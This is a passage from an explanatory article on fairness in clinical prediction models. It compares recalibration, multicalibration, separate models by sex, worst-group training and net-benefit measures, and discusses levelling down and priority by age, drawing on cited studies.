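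*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to adjusting scores without asking why they are wrong. For example, the original Framingham heart score overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced its average risk factors and disease rates with local ones but did not discuss why the score was too high. The reason matters because if doctors had missed half the women's cases in the table above, the women's original scores would have been too low on average, and recalibration would have lowered them further.

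### One adjustment for everybody

Applying the same adjustment to every group can improve overall calibration while making it less equal between groups. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) used about 9 million records of hospital stays in Ontario to predict whether patients aged 65 or over would be kept in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. About 9% of the records had this outcome, but the researchers trained the model on a sample in which it was more common, so the model's raw scores were far too high.

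They corrected the scores with Platt scaling, the machine-learning name for the intercept-and-slope method above. One adjustment for everybody reduced the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.069. But it widened the gaps in calibration error between groups, particularly between women and men and between people from more and less stable neighbourhoods. (The measure of stability reflects, for example, how many residents live alone or rent.)

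The researchers measured each gap as a ratio, one group's average calibration error divided by the other's. This ratio can rise even when the predicted risks become more accurate for both groups. Suppose a model gives everyone a 30% risk, but the real risk is 12% among 900 women and 6% among 100 men. The errors are 18 and 24 percentage points, a ratio of 1.3. Lowering everyone's score to the overall rate of 11.4% reduces the errors to 0.6 and 5.4 points, but the ratio rises to 9. A shared adjustment can also do harm if the scores are right for women and too high for men, because lowering them all makes the women's too low.

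Ghazalbash and colleagues then fitted separate adjustments for each group. Adjusting by sex made the calibration errors of women and men nearly equal but worked less well for neighbourhood stability. Adjusting by neighbourhood stability brought the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for neighbourhood stability and rural residents remained between 1.21 and 1.36. Ranking within each group hardly changed.

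The exact ratios are uncertain because the reported average calibration error was still 0.138 after the shared adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with an outcome rate of only 9% and a calibration slope of 1.14.

### A loop for overlapping groups

Every patient has both a sex and an age, so correcting scores by age can upset an earlier correction by sex. Correcting for one trait at a time can also miss errors. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk, but the real risk is 5% for younger women and older men and 15% for older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the average real risk is 10% among women, men, younger people and older people, so checking by sex and by age separately reveals no error.

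Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires accurate risks in many overlapping groups at once. Applied to a finished model, it works as a loop:

1. List the groups, and choose a minimum group size and a tolerance α, such as 1 percentage point.
2. Divide each group's patients into score bands, such as 0–10%, and look for a band in which the average score differs from the observed rate by more than α.
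3. Shift the scores in that band by the difference.
4. Check all the groups again, because the shift may have affected patients who belong to several, and repeat until every band is within the tolerance.

If a band's real average error is d, the shift reduces the mean squared error by d² times the band's share of all patients. In the example, each of the four shifts is 5 percentage points and affects a quarter of the patients, so together they lower the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0875. The loop must stop because the error cannot fall below zero. Each shift improves accuracy as long as the difference it corrects is real and not due to chance.

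Requiring calibration within smaller groups also catches errors that calibration by sex alone can miss. A model that gave every woman the average risk for women would be calibrated for women, but its estimates would be too low for those at high risk. Checking calibration among women who smoke would reveal the error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfairness in the data.

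Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, applied an adapted version to two established scores, the pooled cohort equations (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX, which predicts fractures (1,116,324 patients). They combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history to form hundreds of groups.

After an adjustment to the local population, both scores were well calibrated overall but not in many of the groups. The calibration ratio should be 1. For the heart score, it was above 1.49 in a fifth of the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth, according to an earlier abstract of the work on the video site SlidesLive (2019). After the correction, these cut-offs were 1.07 and 0.97. For the fracture score, they moved from 1.25 and 0.87 to 1.03 and 0.95. The variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for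 the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score, and the AUROC rose very slightly.

Barda and colleagues checked the results on the 30% of patients whom the algorithm had not used, but these patients came from the same Israeli health organisation, as the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains last when the population changes. They used a weaker version of the correction, which adjusts each group's average risk without checking every score band. In two experiments, one with patients from a different place and time and one based on migration, it reduced the average calibration error across groups by 71.8%.

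### Combined groups in the emergency department

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to correct for combinations of traits in models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The data covered 160,016 adult visits from MIMIC-IV and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston. The groups combined race or ethnicity with gender, such as Black women or Asian men, and did not include age.

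| Average calibration error across the combined groups | Adults | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Correction for each trait separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Correction for the combined groups | 0.065 | 0.080 |

For adults, correcting for combined groups reduced the error by 22.3%, compared with 11.3% when correcting for one trait at a time. The AUROC stayed at 0.85. At the children's hospital, most of the improvement came from the simpler correction. Correcting for race or ethnicity alone helped more than correcting for gender alone, so the study is weaker evidence about gaps between women and men than about combined groups.

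Multicalibration isn't always worth the extra work. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, most of them not medical. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms did not improve calibration in the worst-served group. They helped more with models that were initially badly calibrated and with large image and language models. Ordinary recalibration sometimes worked almost as well and needed far less computing and no tuning.

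Reserving some patients' data for the correction also leaves less for training the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that training with ordinary calibration sometimes gives better results across groups than reserving data for a separate multicalibration step.

### How many patients does a correction need?

A correction based on few patients can add more error than it removes. If 25 patients in a group have the outcome, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.2, so the true risk for patients with a corrected risk of 5% could be anywhere from about 3.4% to 7.2%. If the odds from the original scores were off by less than about 20%, the group would probably have been better off without the correction. Recalibration by group went wrong in this way at the 20% threshold in the statin study.

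The slope is even harder to estimate, so an analyst with little data might adjust only the intercept or use one adjustment for both sexes. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* found that, among young Dutch adults with chronic psychotic disorders, the full model's intercept needed to rise by 1.23 for men and 1.17 for women, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 3.4 and 3.2. One adjustment would have fitted both sexes well, though the women's multiplier was less certain, with an interval of about 2.5 to 4.2.

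Multicalibration needs more data because it divides patients into many groups and score bands. Hansen and colleagues explain that for the original algorithm, the number of patients needed to guarantee a result grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires 16 times as many patients.

Barda and colleagues set a minimum group size of 5,000. If 3% of a group that size had the outcome, its 150 cases would be enough to estimate the group's overall rate to within about 16%. Lett and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.1% of visits, or about 80 of the adult visits used for fitting. In one such group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, calibration error was 0.119 with the one-trait correction and 0.097 with the combined one. With only 80 visits spread over ten score bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have an error of roughly 0.1. The reported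 p-value for this improvement, below 0.001, overstates the evidence because it comes from 100 random splits of the same visits. The drop among Black women, from 0.102 to 0.089, is more convincing because that group is much larger.

### Separate models for women and men

A separate model for each sex can weight every risk factor differently, so unlike recalibration, it could improve how patients of the same sex are ranked by risk. But each model learns from fewer patients. *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* (Markus) compared shared and separate models on Dutch primary-care records. The models predicted dementia within five years in 30,985 people and hospital readmission within 30 days in 44,938. The study used both logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

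| AUROC | Women, shared model | Women, separate model | Men, shared model | Men, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, logistic regression | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Dementia, XGBoost | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.814 |
| Readmission, logistic regression | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Readmission, XGBoost | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.623 | 0.627 |

Using separate models for women and men hardly changed the Brier scores, so overall performance was no better. The gaps in true and false positive rates between the sexes grew, especially for dementia. A shortage of cases probably contributed, since the shared dementia model was trained on about 530 people who developed the disease, while the women's model had only about 260 and the men's about 270.

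*Sex-specific risk prediction models for aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* also found no clear benefit from separate models for women and men when predicting a type of bleeding around the brain. The shared and separate models had the same C-index for women, and the difference for men could be due to chance.

*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports the opposite. Averaged over five ways of splitting the data, the AUROC for women was 0.87 with a separate model and 0.80 with the shared one, and for men it was 0.82 with a separate model and 0.72 with the shared one. But the AUROC of the women's model ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 depending on the split, and the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only about 31 women. Afrose and Song also found that customised models predicted better for minority groups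 in unbalanced clinical data. Separate models may therefore be worth testing when one group dominates the data, but a developer should keep them only if they predict better than the shared model on new patients.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training can favour a large group over a small one, because the large group contributes more to the average loss. Worst-group training instead looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

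minimise over models f: the maximum over groups k of the average loss of f in group k.

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss as training proceeds. Making the model worse for the better-served group does not improve the algorithm's objective, whereas it can reduce a penalty on unequal error rates.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested this method on hospital and intensive-care records, with groups defined by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. They also tried training a separate model for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, and choosing the finished model that performed best in its worst-served group. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training on everyone's data.

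The largest cohort had 212,140 Stanford patients. For death in hospital, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. By age, the AUROC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 but 0.73 for those under 30 and those 75 and over. Worst-group training by age lowered the AUROC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients.

A group's loss depends on how common the outcome is, which complicates worst-group training. About 0.7% of the patients under 30 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 and over. A model that gave every patient their age group's death rate would have an average loss of 0.04 for the youngest group and 0.17 for the oldest. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients, even though the ordinary model ranked the youngest just as poorly. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this unavoidable part of the loss. That version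 did the least damage but did not generally beat ordinary training.

Calibration improved in some cases. Using separate models by age cut the average calibration error for patients under 30 from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points, a meaningful change in a group where so few die. Pfohl and colleagues caution that they mostly used flexible models and large datasets, so these methods might help more in smaller cohorts.

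Lett and colleagues had more success with a related method designed to lower the highest false negative rate of any group. For adults, it reduced the average false negative rate across the combined groups from 14.2% to 12.5%, with almost no change in AUROC. But a model can miss fewer admissions without predicting risks accurately, so a hospital that relies on the scores would still have to check calibration.

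### New data

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require data from more of its patients, or new predictors that make its outcomes less uncertain. More data will help if the model has not yet learned the group's patterns. Once it has, only better predictors can improve how well it ranks the group's patients by risk.

A hospital can fine-tune a finished model by continuing its training on local patients. This changes the weights of the risk factors, so it can improve ranking as well as calibration. But as with the veterans' kidney-injury model, the update may narrow a gap only where the new data came from.

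## Should the aim be equal errors, accurate risks or benefit to each group?

A developer who can measure the gaps and correct the scores still has to decide what the corrections should achieve. Defenders of equal error rates focus on how likely the model is to miss patients who are ill, while defenders of accurate risks focus on whether doctors treat patients with the same score alike. Others care more about whether patients in each group end up healthier.

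### The patient whom the model misses

Suppose a woman and a man have the same blocked artery. A model misses 30% of sick women and 15% of sick men, so she is twice as likely to go home untreated. The scores may be accurate for women in general, but that does not help her. This is the intuition behind equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman adds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive value concerns what a doctor should believe, while fairness concerns how the doctor treats people. Hellman considers an unequal balance of errors a warning sign of unfairness, not proof of it.

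Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, turned this intuition into a clinical argument. Each patient starts with a value of 1 and loses the expected cost of the model's errors:

V = 1 − α₀ × P(flagged ∣ healthy) × P(healthy) − α₁ × P(missed ∣ sick) × P(sick).

Here α₀ is the harm from a false alarm and α₁ the harm from a missed case. Only a missed case can harm people who are sick, so sick women and men do equally well if the model misses them equally often. Healthy women and men do equally well if false alarms are equally common in both groups. Equalised odds therefore means that women and men benefit equally among the sick and among the healthy. A perfect model would satisfy equalised odds but might not satisfy demographic parity, which is why Pfohl and colleagues reject demographic parity for clinical use.

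Defenders of equal errors admit that the formula they chose leaves out patients' preferences, limits on treatment places, differences in how well treatment works, and biased diagnoses. The formula also shows that equalising errors can harm both groups. In the invented cohort of older and younger patients, a 10% threshold implies that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. With one threshold for everybody, the errors do as much harm as 660 false alarms among the 1,000 older patients and 485 among the 1,000 younger ones. The lottery that equalises both error rates raises these totals to about 925 and 597. Equalising errors among the sick does this harm because a clinic must act on risk, without knowing who will fall ill.

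### Same danger, same care

If a woman and a man each have a 12% risk, and treatment works equally well for both, they can expect the same benefit. Treating only one of them because of sex looks like discrimination. Estimating risk accurately and applying the same treatment threshold to everyone prevents this, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend that approach in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018).

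In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden supports calibration with a thought experiment. Everyone gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Somebody then predicts each toss from the printed chance. It is hard to imagine a fairer method, but if one room happens to contain more heavily weighted coins, the error rates in the two rooms will differ. The example counts against every standard statistical criterion Hedden considers except calibration within groups. Robert Long, another philosopher, argues similarly that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves.

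The coin example shows that unequal error rates can arise without anyone being wronged, but those in a hospital may not have arisen that way. People in the example were assigned to rooms by chance, whereas past undertreatment may be part of the reason some patients are now at high risk. Even if it is, a doctor needs to know the real risk, and a score that understated it would add to the harm.

A more serious weakness of calibration is that a developer could achieve it by giving every woman the average risk for women, without looking for better predictors. The argument for calibration also assumes that patients at equal risk have the same amount to gain from treatment. In the GRACE research, the patients most likely to die were often not the ones who gained most from early treatment.

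### Counting what patients gain

Net benefit measures the gain from a treatment rule by counting its successes and subtracting its needless treatments, weighted by how bad they are. The weight comes from the threshold. Let a be the value of treating a person who has the disease and c the value of leaving that person untreated. Let b and d be the corresponding values for someone without the disease. At the threshold t, treating and not treating are equally good:

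t × a + (1 − t) × b = t × c + (1 − t) × d.

Rearranging gives (d − b)/(a − c) = t/(1 − t), which is the harm of a needless treatment divided by the benefit of a needed one. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9. With N patients, the formula is

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. For the older patients in the cohort, this is 0.120 − 0.480/9 = 0.067. The clinic's rule does them as much good as finding 67 cases per 1,000 people without a single false alarm.

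| | Older | Younger | Younger, with true positive rate raised to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 20 | 56 |
| False positives | 480 | 80 | 759 |
| Net benefit | 0.067 | 0.011 | −0.029 |

If nine needless treatments count as much as one detected case, the 679 extra needless treatments outweigh the benefit of detecting 75 cases, but the change finds only 36. The correction therefore harms the younger patients it was meant to help. Their net benefit is below zero, so they would be better off if the clinic treated none of them.

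This result depends on the predicted risks being accurate. Like the statin results, it also assumes that both groups have equally good records, that there are enough places for everyone above the threshold, and that treatment has the same effects and drawbacks in both groups, so that 10% is the right threshold for each.

The extra patients have a 5% risk, so treating them does good only if the right threshold for younger people is below 5%. It would be if preventing the disease in a younger person were worth more than about 2.1 times as much as in an older one, and treatment had the same drawbacks for both. But then the clinic should treat all 900 of the patients with a 5% risk. Matching the true positive rates would require treating a random 714 of them, which is not the best choice at any threshold.

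Making a clinical calculator's errors more equal between groups can also leave patients' average estimated outcome unchanged. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, which helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. In 2022, its developers removed race from the inputs and added the length of the fever and any earlier infections. The true positive rates for Black children and other children became more equal. The researchers then used a decision tree to model each child's path through catheter, antibiotics and recovery, and estimated an average outcome score of 0.950 for both versions of the calculator.

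The difference between the two groups of children fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which Anderson and colleagues report was not a significant change (p = 0.44). But they also give the change as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally mean a p-value of about 0.002. One of these figures must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence that outcomes did not become fairer. It also valued outcomes by what an insurer or family might pay, so it gave little weight to a child's pain from the catheter. The catheter recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children, even though the average stayed the same.

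### Comparing groups with different base rates

Net benefit is useful for choosing between rules within a group but misleading for comparing groups, because its maximum depends on how many people in the group fall ill. Only 6.5% of the clinic's younger patients fall ill, so even a perfect model could not give them a net benefit above 0.065. The limit for older patients is 0.140. The clinic's rule gives older patients six times the net benefit of younger ones, which does not by itself make the rule unfair to the young.

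Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues trace the problem to a term that the usual derivation drops, in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. If π is the base rate, the average value per patient at the best threshold is

d + (c − d)π + (a − c) × net benefit.

Analysts normally ignore the first two terms because no model can change them. But the second depends on the base rate, so it differs between groups. Without it, a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, even though it leaves far more illness untreated where the disease is common. Setting d = 1 for a healthy, untreated person and c = 0 for a sick, untreated one gives the subgroup net benefit:

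1 − π + λ × net benefit.

The factor λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using the relative risk reduction from trials as its value.

Suppose treatment prevents 60% of cases in the invented cohort. The table shows the subgroup net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| | Older | Younger | Gap |
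|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 860 | 935 | 75 |
| One 10% threshold | 900 | 942 | 42 |
| Younger group's true positive rate raised to match | 900 | 918 | 18 |

The ordinary rule helps both younger and older patients, and it narrows the gap between them because the older patients were worse off to begin with. Matching the true positive rates narrows the gap further, but only by making younger people worse off than if nobody had been treated. A narrower gap is therefore not enough reason to recommend a policy. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues advise maximising the benefit to the group that benefits least.

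They tried the measure on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their model predicted type 2 diabetes within five years, and anyone with a risk of 15% or more would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. These are the results per 10,000 people:

| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the programme | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
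| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian participants shrank by 48 (interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants and gave them 32 less benefit. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap by 25 but harmed both groups.

The examples concern ethnicity and deprivation, but the same formula applies to sex and age. The results depend on the values chosen for t and λ, and people can reasonably disagree about both. Any errors in the recorded diagnoses also affect subgroup net benefit.

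### When places run out

Without a limit on places, helping one group takes nothing from another, so a developer can use the best rule for each group and the whole population will also do as well as possible. Groups compete when places are limited, as with livers for transplant.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this with a lung cancer model for 480,488 people. At a 1.5% threshold, just under 5% of them would qualify for a scan. The researchers then compared policies for a hypothetical health service that could scan only 3%, each giving the most deprived fifth of the population a lower threshold than everyone else. Compared with the policy that had the most overall benefit, the one that did most for the deprived group raised that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall benefit by 0.8.

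They call the overall difference very small. But the deprived group is only a fifth of the population, so its gain adds about 0.84 to the overall figure. The loss among the other four-fifths must therefore subtract about 1.64, roughly twice as much. The benefit of the whole programme is also small. Given the gains they report for each fifth, it cannot be more than about 2.7 per 10,000 overall, even with no limit on scans. A health service might still choose to help the most deprived, but the loss to everyone else would be large relative to the programme's total benefit.

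Suppose the clinic in the invented cohort has 300 places for the 700 patients with a 20% risk. About 60 of the 300 patients chosen would otherwise have fallen ill, whoever they are, so the overall net benefit is the same even though the standards lead to different allocations.

| Rule for the 300 places | Older patients treated | Younger patients treated | True positive rate, older | True positive rate, younger |
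|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk, equal chance of treatment | 257 | 43 | 37% | 13% |
| Equal opportunity | 205 | 95 | 29% | 29% |
| Worse-off group first | 300 | 0 | 43% | 0% |

Equal opportunity is easiest to defend in this setting. It causes no extra illness, and it gives younger people who will fall ill the same chance of treatment as older people who will. An older patient could object that 95% of younger people with a 20% risk get a place but only 34% of older people with that same risk do. The clinic has to decide whether fairness is owed to people with equal risks, to people who will turn out to be sick, or to the group with the most disease, because improving the model can't settle that question.

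### Is it ever right to level down?

The best-known argument against equal error rates is in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023). In its example, a model for predicting lung cancer misses the disease more often in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" results for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so the developer stops when there are too many. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by changing some white patients' results from "high risk" to "low risk", which leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

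Fairness software tends to make results worse for the better-off group because a rule that two rates must be equal doesn't set how high they should be. A true positive rate of 40% in both groups satisfies it as well as 90% does. The software looks for equal rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible, which usually means changing borderline results in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits and found that results got worse for the better-off group in each. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which group was made worse off.

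The objection has a long history in moral philosophy. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for everyone in a lifeboat to drown than for one person to die so that the others could live, which hardly anyone accepts. Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can say that a levelled-down model is better in one respect, because it is more equal, and still reject it because people die. Egalitarians can keep their theory this way, but they haven't given a hospital a reason to use the model.

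Other replies appeal to what levelling down might achieve later. If a college spends far more on men's sport than on women's and cannot afford to match it, cutting the men's budget may be the only fair solution. That argument works for money, scans and donor livers, because what is taken from one group can go to another. It doesn't work for accurate diagnosis, because diagnosing men correctly doesn't leave fewer correct diagnoses for women.

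Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A hospital might suspend a model for all its patients until the developer made it work for women. But a patient with an undetected cancer may not be able to wait, as the couples could. Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that levelling down can express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court allowed the closure in 1971.

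They propose "levelling up", in which the developer sets a minimum rate that the model must reach in every group. This avoids pointless harm to the better-served group, but a minimum true positive rate can still harm the worse-served one. If the clinic in the invented cohort had to detect at least 60% of cases in each age group, it would need to treat 380 more younger patients, and net benefit in the younger group would fall to −0.010. Setting a minimum for net benefit instead would avoid this problem.

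### Is age a special case?

Because people pass through every age group, a rule that favours one age is less obviously unfair than a rule that favours one sex. Some people go further and argue that the young should get priority.

Part of their argument is only about counting benefits properly. Suppose that preventing the disease gives a younger person three times as many healthy years as an older one, with the same drawbacks. If 10% is the right threshold for older patients, the right one for younger patients is 1/28, or 3.6%. All 1,000 younger patients in the cohort would then qualify, and the model would miss 14% of older cases and none of the younger ones. This calculation counts a year of life the same at any age.

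The "fair innings" argument, which the health economist Alan Williams defended in 1997, gives youth special weight. It holds that everyone is entitled to a reasonable length of life, so a year matters more for someone who has not yet reached that length. Under this argument, 100 of the 300 places would go to the younger patients and 200 to the older ones. Under subgroup net benefit, all 300 would go to the older group, because that measure is based on current illness and not on the years people have already lived.

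The philosopher John Harris has objected that a person of 75 who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, just as a younger person does. Age is also a crude guide to how much life someone has left, and priority by age can easily lead to neglect of the old. Men die earlier than women on average, so anyone who gives priority to the young because they have had fewer years also needs a reason not to give priority to men.

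A clinic can correct a score that is wrong for older people without settling this dispute. Doctors need to know their older patients' real risk, whatever priority those patients deserve.

### What reviewers recommend and what developers report

The most thorough review of fairness measures for clinical models leans more towards benefit than equal errors. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, published in May 2026, found 63 measures, 19 of them designed for healthcare, in 42 studies. The 2025 preprint by Matos and colleagues found 62 measures, 18 of them designed for healthcare, in 41 studies. In both versions, subgroup net benefit is the only one that measures clinical utility.

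| Measure | Advice in the 2026 review |
|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution, and report false positives too |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution, if risk does not differ between groups |
| Equal calibration | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
| Equal AUROC | Recommended alongside a calibration measure |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

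Matos and colleagues reject equalised odds because it merges two error rates into one measure that is hard to interpret. They do not claim that it harms patients. They also say that subgroup net benefit needs more testing. In general, they prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to requiring equality between groups. Chris Russell co-wrote both this review and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, so the two are not fully independent.

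The review gives a good reason to watch gaps even when everyone benefits. Models tend to get worse as patients and hospitals change, and a model may stop working first for the group that gained least at the start.

Few developers have provided the figures that any of these standards would require. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 of the 27 items in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* as urging developers to consider the effect on underserved groups. The statement is cautious about fairness measures and does not specify which one to use. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want developers to routinely report net benefit for each subgroup.

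Rountree and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found no fairness measures in 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Eight of the papers had separate models for women and men. The papers date from 2013 to 2023, before the TRIPOD+AI guideline was published, so they don't show whether developers now follow it.

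The count of zero also depends on the definition of a fairness measure. Rountree and colleagues say that papers fairly often compared AUROCs by sex or race, which Matos and colleagues would count as a fairness measure. The papers rarely discussed what those differences meant for fairness. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a separate review of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported a fairness measure. Most did not analyse performance by demographic group.
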